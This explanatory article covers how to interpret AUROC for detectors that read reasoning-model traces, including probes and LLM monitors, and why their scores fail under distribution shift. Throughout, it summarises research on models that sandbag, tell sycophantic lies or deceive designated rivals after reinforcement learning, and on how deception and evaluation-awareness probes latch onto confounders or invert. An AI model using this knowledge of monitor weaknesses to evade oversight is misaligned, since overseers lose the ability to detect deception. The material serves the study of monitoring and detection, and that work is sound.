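# Interpreting AUROC for detectors of model reasoning under distribution shift

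## What the detectors look for and what AUROC measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Safety researchers read traces for signs of behaviour that may not show in the final answer, such as cheating on a test or deferring to whatever the user seems to believe. Because nobody can read millions of traces by hand, researchers build detectors that score each trace for how likely it is to have a stated property. They usually summarise a detector's quality with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random trace with the property scores higher than a random trace without it.

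Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for testing such detectors, with datasets and baseline results, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026). They reasoned that a capable language model, asked to read a trace, already does so well at most monitoring that improvements are hard to measure, so they looked for tasks where such a monitor falls short on unfamiliar data. A weak score for a language-model monitor on these tasks is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. Ivanova and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the tasks do not resemble realistic deployment. The testbed grew out of a five-task version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* (2026). A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts and a language-model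 agent with interpretability tools, and finds that no method dominates.

### Properties and labels

To test a detector, researchers need to know which traces have the property it is supposed to detect. For some properties, such as whether a model is about to stop thinking, researchers cannot tell from the trace alone. If they cut a trace off at some point and let the model continue, it might stop soon on one attempt and run on for pages on another, because models sample their words at random. Researchers can therefore learn little from a single continuation about the tendency that the detector is supposed to pick up.

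The remedy is to resample, which means running the model many times from the same point and labeling the case by the distribution of results. Ivanova and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier papers, *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*. In their termination task, they cut traces of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, just before a passage that states an answer, and generate 50 continuations from each cut. A case counts as positive if, in at least 45 of the 50, the model closes its thinking between 20 and 60 tokens (word pieces) after the cut. It counts as negative if, in at least 45, the model keeps thinking for more than 200 tokens or never stops. They discard the rest. The remaining labels are reliable, but a detector in use would also have to score the undecided cases that the test set lacks.

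Resampling takes a lot of compute, so the training data for this task are labeled by position instead. Positives come from 25 to 55 tokens before the known end of a trace, and negatives come from at least 300 tokens before it. The training set has 46,160 cases with rough labels, and the test set has 58 with careful ones.

The test for deference to a hint has Qwen answer a multiple-choice question 50 times without a hint and 50 times with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. What do you think?" The switch rate is how much the hint raises the share of rollouts (sampled runs of the model) that give the hinted answer. If a question's switch rate is high, hinted rollouts that give the hinted answer count as hint-following. If it is close to zero, rollouts that give the model's usual answer count as independent. The hint always points to the correct answer, because in an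 earlier design with wrong hints a monitor could score above 0.96 AUROC largely by checking whether the model had answered correctly. Ivanova and colleagues give two different pairs of switch-rate cut-offs, 0.25 and 0.02 in one place and 0.30 and 0.10 in another, so anyone rebuilding the labels should use the released data.

Labelling single rollouts this way is difficult, as *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example. Suppose a model without a hint guesses among four options, and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor in 80% of rollouts and guesses in the rest, which raises the hinted answer to 85%. The hint was responsible for 80 of every 85 hinted answers, or 94%. An experimenter who knows only the two rates can be sure that it was responsible for at least the difference between them, 60 of every 85, or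 71%, but can't tell which rollouts those are. The testbed has the same problem. On a question where the hint raises the correct answer from 50% to 80% of rollouts, as few as three in eight of the traces labelled as hint-following may be due to the hint. No detector could separate such labels perfectly, however well it recognised deference. For a related task, in which the user states an opinion on a moral dispute, Ivanova and colleagues limit the problem by requiring that the model reach the suggested verdict less than 15% of the time when the user gives no opinion.

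A third kind of property depends on how a trace compares with the others the model could have written. For example, when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, Qwen says yes in 77% of rollouts and no in 23%. In the atypical-answer task, the detector receives one rollout and must classify its answer as the common one or the rare one. Ivanova and colleagues sample each question at least 200 times, keep questions where the rare answer appears in 10% to 33% of rollouts, and draw 15 rollouts of each kind, matched for length. The label is exact, but it depends on the whole distribution of answers, and the detector sees only one rollout. The researchers leave open whether a single trace contains the information needed to predict the label at all.

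Seven of the nine tasks have yes-or-no labels. Four of these have already been described. The other three are to determine whether Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, will issue a command to delete itself after a user has repeatedly told it that it is wrong; whether a trace will raise or lower the confidence that Qwen later reports; and whether a trace is unusually long or short for its prompt. The remaining two of the nine tasks are to estimate how undecided the model is partway through a trace and to choose which sentences to keep when shortening one. AUROC does not apply to these two because they have no positives and negatives to rank.

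### The detectors

The simplest detector in the testbed is a TF-IDF classifier. It turns a trace into a list of weighted word counts, giving a word more weight the more often it occurs in the trace and the fewer other traces contain it. A logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each word from labelled examples and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier can use only vocabulary. If "therefore" occurs more often in traces that are near their end than in other traces, the classifier can use that difference, but it cannot use the argument in which the word occurs.

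Probes are small classifiers too, but they work from activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The linear probe in the testbed applies one set of weights to the activations, by default those at the last token. The attention probe uses activations from nearly the whole sequence and learns which positions should count most. The SAE probe first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts them into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then fits a logistic regression to the features that correlate best with the label.

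LLM monitors need no such training. Ivanova and colleagues prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the trace and a description of the task, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot). Each kind of monitor has one version that returns only a verdict and another that returns a confidence from 0 to 100. Only the confidence version gives the graded scores needed for ranking, so the researchers report AUROC only for that version. They note that the comparison with the other detectors is uneven, because on the termination task a probe or TF-IDF classifier learns from tens of thousands of examples, while a monitor gets few or none.

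### From scores to AUROC

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. It flags every trace that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of traces with the property that are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of traces without the property that are flagged. The true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR.

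Suppose a detector scores three traces that have the property at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four traces that lack it at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each time the threshold drops below another score, the detector flags one more trace.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
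| 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. It starts at the lower left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where it flags everything. In the example, the curve is a staircase with height 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 10/12, or about 0.83.

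Counting pairs gives the same result. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all four negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than every negative except the one at 0.8, so the positive scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs. The two methods agree because each negative accounts for one step along the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of positives that score higher than that negative. Adding up the area therefore gives the share of all pairs in which the positive scores higher. A tied pair counts as half. Many papers call this quantity AUC, and medical statisticians also call it the concordance or c-statistic.

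When the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the area has a closed formula. Let the positives have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the negatives μ₀ and σ₀. Draw one of each and subtract. The difference is again normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀², and the positive wins whenever the difference is above zero. Hence

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With both standard deviations equal to 1, a gap of half a unit between the means gives an AUROC of 0.64, a gap of one unit 0.76, two units 0.92 and three units 0.98. Even at 0.76, in other words, the two sets of scores overlap heavily. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (2024) gives the formula with a warning that real data do not follow the normal model exactly, least of all in small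 samples, where counting pairs is the more practical method. For detectors of reasoning the formula is mainly useful for seeing what moves the number. Pushing the means apart raises AUROC, and more spread in either class pulls it back towards 0.5.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises the ROC curve across all thresholds, including those nobody would use, and two curves of different shape can have the same area. When scores are normally distributed in each class, *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the TPR at a false positive rate t as Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(t)), with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁, where the subscript 1 denotes positives and 0 negatives. Suppose two detectors each have class means one unit apart. The first has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, while the second has 1.3 among positives and about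 0.56 among negatives. Both have an AUROC of 0.76, but at a false positive rate of 10%, the first detects 39% of positives and the second 59%.

AUROC also does not depend on the scores' values, only on their order. Squaring all the scores in the small example, or dividing them all by ten, leaves the results of all 12 comparisons unchanged. The review of cut-points states the general rule that AUROC does not change under any monotonic transformation of the scale. The transformation has to be increasing, since one that reverses the order turns every win into a loss. This rule is convenient for comparing a probe's output with an LLM monitor's 0-to-100 confidence, which have no common unit. It also means that a high AUROC is not evidence that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% probability.

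Finally, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of traces that have the property. If we replace each negative in the example with a hundred copies, the positive scores higher in 1,000 of 1,200 pairs instead of 10 of 12, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.4, the number of false cases the detector flags rises from one to a hundred, while the number of true cases stays at three.

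### g-mean²

Because AUROC does not measure performance at any particular threshold, Ivanova and colleagues use g-mean² as their main measure. Guan and colleagues adapted this score for judging monitors. It equals TPR × TNR at a fixed threshold, which is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. The last column of the table lists g-mean² for the small example, where it ranges from 0 to 0.75 while the detector's AUROC stays at 0.83.

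A detector that flags a share q of traces at random has a TPR of q and a TNR of 1 − q, so its g-mean² is q(1 − q). This is highest when q is one half, where it equals 0.25, the value usually taken as chance. If the detector flags 90% of traces at random, it falls to 0.09. A g-mean² below 0.25 can therefore result from a badly placed threshold as well as from a bad ranking, and g-mean² alone doesn't show which.

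Guan and colleagues prefer g-mean² to accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flags that are correct) because accuracy and F1 both change with the base rate. A monitor with a TPR and a TNR of 0.99 has a g-mean² of 0.98 on any mix of cases, but its F1 falls from 0.99 when half the cases are positive to about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. When positives are common, a monitor that flags everything can also have a high F1, even though its g-mean² is zero.

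They replace the ordinary TPR for interventions such as the professor's hint, where nobody knows which rollouts the hint changed. They divide the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the hint must have caused, and cap the result at 1. In their four-option example that smallest share is 71%, so a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers scores 0.85 and one that flags 71% or more scores 1. The adjusted rate depends only on how many traces the monitor flags, not which ones. Ivanova and colleagues adopt it for the hint task and the user-opinion task, so a g-mean² from either of these is not quite comparable with one from a task such as the termination task.

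### Testing on data of another kind

A detector can do well on a test set by relying on a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in that dataset but isn't the property of interest. Traces that are about to end are longer on average than traces that are not, so a classifier could do fairly well at the termination task by measuring length. Ivanova and colleagues guard against this by balancing positives and negatives within each 500-token band of length and within each prompt. Such precautions never cover every possible confounder, which is one reason to test under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to train or tune a detector and the data it is applied to. A test is in-distribution if its data resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ in some stated way.

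For most tasks in the testbed, the detector stays the same and the test set changes. Detectors of deference to a user's opinion are trained on moral anecdotes from Reddit, and the out-of-distribution test has Qwen judge whether Reddit comments are sarcastic. The out-of-distribution test for the professor's hint and for atypical answers uses PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks such as getting marker off furniture. Detectors that predict reported confidence are trained on ethical dilemmas and tested on mathematical puzzles.

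The termination and self-deletion tasks reverse this design. Each has one test set, drawn from mathematical and logic puzzles, and two training sets: one of similar puzzles, and one that mixes chemistry questions, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and other reasoning problems. On these two tasks, "out-of-distribution" means that the detector was trained on the mixture. The advantage of using a single test set is that a gap between the two results cannot come from one test set being harder than the other, as it can on the remaining tasks. However, this design measures how well training on varied material carries over to puzzles, not how well a detector trained on puzzles would perform elsewhere. Ivanova and colleagues chose it because test cases take more resources to make than training cases, and they plan to rerun both tasks with the conventional design.

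For each probe, Ivanova and colleagues try 99 evenly spaced thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on a validation set, which is kept separate from the training and test data, and choose the one with the highest g-mean². They then use that threshold for both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. For termination and self-deletion, where each training set has its own validation set, the threshold for a detector trained on the mixture is chosen on chemistry questions and then applied to puzzles. Someone who deploys a detector without labelled examples of the data it will encounter is in a similar position. Because the threshold is fixed, the out-of-distribution g-mean² depends both on how well the probe ranks examples and on how well the old threshold suits the new data, so they also report AUROC.

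## What a score near or below 0.5 means

A poor AUROC has several possible causes, even though the metric doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5, and so does one that gives every trace the same score. The traces may contain no sign of the property, but the AUROC describes only one detector on one test set, and five other explanations also fit the result.

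| Explanation of a score near 0.5 | Test |
|---|---|
| The test set is too small to show a difference | Compare the distance from 0.5 with the standard error under chance, or shuffle the labels |
| The score is informative, but both high and low values indicate the property | Plot the scores of each class |
| The detector ranks two groups of traces in opposite orders | Compute AUROC within each group |
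| The input holds a signal that this method cannot use | Try another method on the same input |
| The detector learned a pattern that does not carry over to the new data | Train a detector on labelled data of the new kind |
| The input holds no signal | None is conclusive; the case grows as the other tests come up empty |

### How far chance moves the score

Suppose a detector's scores have nothing to do with the labels. Then every way of distributing the labels over the ranked traces is equally likely, and AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

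SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)),

where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. For the small example with three positives and four negatives, this gives 0.24, so the AUROC of 0.83 is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. With so few traces the probability can also be counted directly. There are 35 ways to place three positives among seven ranks, and four of them win at least 10 of the 12 pairs. A worthless detector would therefore do this well 11% of the time.

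When each class has n traces, the standard error is close to 1/√(6n). When one class is much rarer, it is close to 1/√(12n), where n is the size of the rare class. With ten positives and far more negatives, the standard error is about 0.09, and adding more negatives barely reduces it. These formulas apply only to testing a score against 0.5, and an interval around a score such as 0.9 needs a different calculation.

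In the follow-up-question task of Ivanova and colleagues, a detector predicts whether a trace will raise or lower Qwen's reported confidence. To make the labels, the researchers sampled 100 exchanges per prompt, each ending in a confidence rating from 1 to 10, and took the five traces whose ratings were furthest from the average. They then forced each trace onto 15 new conversations and kept those that caused a statistically significant shift in the rating. The out-of-distribution test set has 44 traces of each class. On this set, the attention probe has a g-mean² near zero and an AUROC of 0.6. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probe captures some signal across domains but has a badly placed threshold.

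The standard error is 0.062. A detector that scored traces at random would get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of test sets this size, so 0.6 is not distinguishable from chance. The actual uncertainty is probably larger, because the 88 traces come from only 32 prompts, and traces that share a prompt are not independent. The attention probe was also one of six methods with an AUROC on this task. If six random detectors were tested independently, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one reached 0.6. Ivanova and colleagues are right that a g-mean² near zero doesn't rule out a useful ranking, but this AUROC doesn't establish one. They would need roughly 130 independent traces per class to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.6.

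The same caution applies to the termination task, where the LLM monitors that give confidence scores reach an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62 in-distribution. Ivanova and colleagues take this to mean that the monitors can rank the cases to some extent. But with 58 test cases, about half of them positive, the standard error is 0.076, so 0.62 is only 1.6 standard errors above chance. When trained on the mixed data, the probes all score above 0.90, which is more than five standard errors above chance.

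The formula assumes independent traces and few ties, but LLM monitors often produce many ties because they tend to give round-number scores. A permutation test is more flexible. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and recomputes the AUROC, then counts how often a shuffled result is at least as high as the real one. If several traces come from one prompt, the shuffling has to preserve that grouping.

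For a detector that was fixed before the test, shuffling the test labels is enough. Cross-validation splits the data into folds and tests on each fold a model trained on the others, so every step that learns from the data has to be repeated after each shuffle. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), a medical study, shuffled its labels 100 times and each time repeated the feature selection and the correction for differences between data sources in every fold. In an early analysis, the researchers had applied the correction to all the data before splitting it, and one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995, which they recognised as leakage and discarded.

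A permutation test can show that scores and labels are associated but not why, so a detector that relies on a confounder will also pass.

### Informative scores that average out

Even when AUROC is near 0.5 on a large test set, a detector's scores can carry information about the property, because AUROC measures only how often positives score above negatives. Suppose two positives score 0.1 and 0.9, and two negatives score 0.4 and 0.6. The positive at 0.9 scores above both negatives and the positive at 0.1 scores below both, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Yet a rule that flags every score below 0.25 or above 0.75 classifies all four correctly.

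The AUROC is also 0.5 when the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same mean but different spreads. But if the positives have three times the standard deviation of the negatives, a threshold that flags 1% of negatives flags 22% of positives, so the detector would still have some practical use. A plot of the scores for each class shows this pattern. Any new rule based on the plot needs testing on other data, because a flexible enough rule can separate almost any small sample.

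An AUROC near 0.5 can also result from opposite rankings in two groups of traces, which cancel when the groups are pooled. For example, a classifier whose score rises as a trace leans more towards "yes" might be used to tell rare answers from common ones. The rare answers would get high scores on dilemmas where Qwen seldom says yes, and low scores on dilemmas where it seldom says no. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally frequent and otherwise alike, the pooled AUROC is 0.5, even if it is 0.95 on one kind and 0.05 on the other.

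Computing AUROC separately for each group reveals the cancellation, provided the researcher picks the groups beforehand. Halving a test set of 44 positives and 44 negatives raises the standard error from 0.062 to 0.088, and a researcher who tries twenty ways of splitting the data should expect about one or two groups to look unusual by chance.

### Signals that one method misses

If the scores of the two classes overlap completely in every group, the detector has found no signal. The traces may still contain one, and checking requires a positive control, which is a test that should succeed if the signal is present. Another detector that does well on the same traces can serve as the control.

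The termination task has such a control. All the probes do well there, which shows that Qwen's activations contain a signal. The TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word counts, also beats the LLM monitors by a wide margin, so at least part of the signal is in the text that the monitors read. Ivanova and colleagues point out that they tried only GPT-5.2 at medium effort, with a few prompts, and that another monitor might solve the task.

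A control meant to explain a detector's failure has to use the same input as that detector. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how well text monitors and attention probes predict the answer a model will eventually give. It identifies stretches of "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing without disclosing an answer that the probe can already decode with high confidence. In such a stretch, a text classifier may score 0.5 because the text holds no signal, while a probe on the activations does well.

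If two traces use the same words, a TF-IDF classifier that counts single words can't distinguish one in which the model solves the problem and then checks the hint from one in which it reads the hint and then constructs a solution. The input has no usable signal for that classifier, though someone reading the two traces would see the difference.

If people read a trace carefully and find no sign of the property, that is weak evidence that none exists. In *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts often do no better than chance, but a combination of all the methods, chosen on in-distribution results, beats the human baseline out-of-distribution on six of seven tasks.

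### The atypical-answer task

The atypical-answer task, in which the detector must tell rare answers from common ones, is the hardest case in the testbed to interpret because no control has clearly succeeded on it. The test sets seem large enough to detect a weak signal. The in-distribution set has 795 rollouts of each class and the out-of-distribution set has 330 of each, which give standard errors of 0.014 and 0.022. A true AUROC of 0.55 would be 3.5 standard errors above chance in-distribution and 2.2 out-of-distribution, although the rollouts come from only 53 and 22 questions.

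Most methods have a g-mean² close to the chance level of 0.25. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty over the course of the trace gets about 0.25. The TF-IDF classifier is at chance both in-distribution (0.246) and under distribution shift (0.241), so although it keeps 98% of its score and Ivanova and colleagues describe it as the most stable method, this isn't evidence that it is robust. LLM monitors do better than probes in-distribution, which suggests that whatever signal there is lies in the meaning of the text.

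Ivanova and colleagues leave open whether the signal is missing from a single trace, subtle, or beyond the methods they tried. It could well be missing, because a trace usually shows which answer Qwen is heading for, but not necessarily which answer it gives more often to that question. A monitor might guess Qwen's usual answer from the answer it would give itself. They checked this by putting each dilemma to GPT-5.2 50 times and did not find high agreement with Qwen's usual answers.

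Training a detector on other rollouts of the same questions would be a poor control. It could learn that "yes" is the common answer to the shoplifting question and score near 1 on that question without learning anything about rare answers in general. Giving the detector the common answer to each question would be more informative. If its score then rose to near 1, that would suggest it originally failed because it lacked information about the distribution of answers, not because it couldn't use the trace.

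An experiment of this kind can show that certain detectors, with a certain amount of training data, stay below a certain AUROC, but it cannot prove that the signal is absent.

### Patterns that do not transfer

When a detector works in-distribution but scores near 0.5 on new data, the new data may lack the signal, or the detector may have learned the wrong thing. The direct way to find out which is to train a detector on some of the new data and test it on the rest.

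Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using role-playing scenarios in which the model has an opportunity to lie. They tested the probe on three other datasets. In one, the model acts as a trader and may conceal in a report that it used insider information. In another, it is asked to confirm that it used none. In the third, called sandbagging, it is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

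The transferred probe scored 0.706 on the report, 0.874 on the confirmation and 0.606 on sandbagging. For the control, Yoo and Skapars trained a new probe on each target dataset using only the 100 directions along which activations vary most in the role-playing data (its principal components). These probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Those 100 directions therefore contain enough information to detect sandbagging at 0.869, so the transferred probe, which had the full activations, did not fail for lack of information.

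The sandbagging test has 246 deceptive and 375 honest responses, so the standard error of its AUROC under chance is 0.024. The AUROC of 0.606 is more than four standard errors above 0.5, so the ranking is weak but very unlikely to be an accident. The attention probe's AUROC on the follow-up-question task is similar, at 0.6, but that result is compatible with no skill.

Yoo and Skapars also searched for components that would let a probe trained on role-playing transfer to sandbagging. When they used labelled sandbagging examples to help choose about 14 components, the probe reached 0.832. Its weights still came entirely from the role-playing data, so that data contained a transferable pattern that ordinary training had not isolated. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without sandbagging labels, the score rose only to 0.662.

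This control is also limited, because a probe trained on sandbagging may pick up traces of the instruction to underperform or some other peculiarity of that dataset. Its AUROC of 0.869 shows that the activations separate the two labels, but not that the separation reflects deception.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. The probes scored above 0.95 within each type and transferred well between types. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its earlier answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one,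 including the sycophantic lies.

Ying and colleagues argue that probes transfer poorly because training fails to find a general direction that exists in the activations. Good results from joint training do not quite prove this, since a single probe could add up several patterns that each work on only one dataset. As further evidence, they extracted five orthogonal directions from the combined data, and each separated true from false with high accuracy across the datasets.

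Joint training doesn't remove the practical difficulty for someone who wants to deploy a detector, because it used labelled sycophantic lies. A developer who has those doesn't have to rely on transfer.

The evaluated model can also cause a low score. Probes trained on statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A detector validated on one version of a model may therefore do worse on the next, even if the test questions stay the same.

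### Scores below 0.5

With 44 positives and 44 negatives, chance can produce an AUROC of 0.4 as easily as one of 0.6. But a score far below 0.5 on a large test set means that the detector ranks traces by something related to the label, but in the wrong order.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) constructed a case in which the cause of a low score is known. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to recover the true bit, using only ally trials. In those trials the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so the training labels don't determine which of the two the probe tracks. In rival trials the two are always opposite, so for any fixed set of scores on those trials, the AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer sum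 to 1.

Jayabahu applied the probe to a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to answer falsely on every rival trial. The probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. This is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, which is what a probe for the prescribed answer would produce. A new probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

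The new probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, and the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that a score below chance does not by itself show that the information is gone.

The reversal can also be specific to one fit of a probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and trained a new probe for each, using only ally trials. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on a separate reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so a low score from a new probe need not mean that the prompt inverted the model's representation of the truth. On the variant with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials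 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. In-distribution validation did not reveal this difference, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

The reversal is partial in Ying and colleagues' data. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Most of those datasets have about 600 statements of each kind, which gives a standard error of 0.017, so the score is too far below 0.5 to be chance. A probe that had learned only to separate true statements from false ones, with the labels swapped, would have scored near 0, so this one must have learned something else as well.

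A text classifier can also score below 0.5, for example when a word that appeared with deference in the training data appears with independent reasoning in the new data.

Before looking for such an explanation, researchers should check whether their own procedure pushes the AUROC below 0.5. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this. It trains a model on all cases but one, scores the remaining case, repeats this for every case and pools the scores. Suppose there are 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the features are uninformative, so the model can only predict the share of positives in its training data. That share is 49 out of 99 when the held-out case is positive and 50 out of 99 when it is negative, so every positive gets a slightly lower score than every negative, and the AUROC is 0.

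Real classifiers show a milder form of the effect. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) generated random features and labels, for which a fair evaluation should average 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which rely less on the average label, both averaged 0.48. When one training case of the class opposite to the held-out case was also removed each time, the balance of the training data stayed constant and logistic regression averaged about 0.5.

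Pooling held-out scores can bias AUROC below 0.5. This bias shrinks when more cases are held out at a time, but it disappears only if the class balance stays fixed. It could affect researchers who hold out one problem at a time and pool the scores of its traces, whenever the share of positives varies between problems. A permutation test that reruns the whole procedure with shuffled labels will reveal the bias, because its results will centre below 0.5.

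Some datasets produce below-chance results under any validation scheme. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on methods for brain imaging, cites earlier work that calls this "antilearning". For example, suppose four data points form the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. If one corner is held out, its two nearest neighbours both belong to the other class, so a classifier that relies on proximity always gets it wrong. The paper also proposes another cause of below-chance results, a mismatch between the design of an experiment and the analysis applied to it.

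### Reversing the score

Swapping the two classes is not a valid way to repair a detector whose AUROC is below 0.5, although it is common advice and appears in *Feature Analysis of Encrypted Malicious Traffic* (2023). The test labels then determine the direction of the detector's scores, so the same labels can't also provide an independent test of it. For the cases that already have labels, the swap does change an AUROC of x to 1 − x, so no classifier can do worse than a coin flip on them.

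If a developer tests a worthless detector on 44 positives and 44 negatives, and reverses its scores whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5, the reported AUROC will average 0.55. The probability of reporting 0.6 or more doubles from about 5% to about 11%. Reversal is more misleading when the evaluation procedure is also biased. Austin and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.23 from leave-one-out cross-validation on data that were random by construction, and reversing the scores would turn this into 0.77.

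Even a genuine reversal doesn't show what the detector measures. In the ally and rival game, reversing the probe's scores would raise its AUROC on rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994, but would probably spoil its ranking of the ally trials, on which it was trained. To use the reversed probe, an overseer would have to know which users are rivals, which in a real system means knowing in advance when the model is likely to deceive. Jayabahu trained another probe on both kinds of trial. In four of the models, its final-layer direction had a cosine similarity of between 0.53 and 0.59 with that of the ally-only probe, whereas a simple reversal would give −1.

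With a fresh labelled sample from the new data, the developer can use the first test set to choose the score's direction, then keep that direction fixed and measure the AUROC on the fresh sample, which should share no prompts with the first. Weaker reversals take more labels to detect. If the true AUROC is 0.28, 20 traces per class will usually be enough. If it is 0.45, the developer needs at least 270 per class before the expected difference from 0.5 reaches two standard errors.

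If labels from the new data are used to choose the detector's direction, the result describes a detector adapted to that data and should be compared with other uses of the same labels, such as retraining. On sandbagging, where the detector's AUROC was 0.606, Yoo and Skapars gained far more from retraining than they could have from reversing the direction. The chosen direction holds only for data like the labeled sample, so a developer who moves the detector to a third kind of problem has to check it again.

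## What a score near 1 means

An AUROC of 0.99 means that, if we pair traces that have the property with traces that don't, the trace with the property gets the higher score in 99 of every 100 pairs. Concluding that the detector has found the property requires assumptions that the AUROC can't confirm: that no confounder separates the two classes, that the label hasn't leaked into the input, that the test set contains no near-copies of training examples, that the negatives are hard enough, and that the label captures what the researcher cares about.

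Near-perfect scores are also easy to get in-distribution. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a separate probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A logistic regression on thousands of activation values can usually separate two sets of text collected in different ways, whatever the difference between them.

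### Confounders

Some researchers use probes to find out whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. They train a probe to separate benchmark questions from user requests, and take its success as evidence that the model recognises evaluations. However, benchmark questions also differ from user requests in format, because they tend to follow rigid templates such as multiple choice.

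*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two explanations. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on benchmark questions and user requests of similar length, classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluations and none of the user requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, and used the opening turns of a dialogue test as conversational evaluations. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations and none of the conversational test items, which showed that it had learned the format. On these two sets alone, its AUROC could be no higher than about 0.055, because every test item scored below a threshold that 94.5% of the rewritten requests exceeded.

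A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, made the error on only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. Devbunova concludes that this probe had learned the context. But its test examples came from the same four collections as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise the collections instead.

The professor's-hint task of Ivanova and colleagues originally had a similar flaw. A rollout that followed a wrong hint ended in a wrong answer, so monitors exceeded 0.96 largely by checking whether the answer was correct. For a detector that returns only yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so a monitor that flagged 97% of the hint-following traces and 5% of the independent ones because their answers were wrong would score 0.96 without using the hint.

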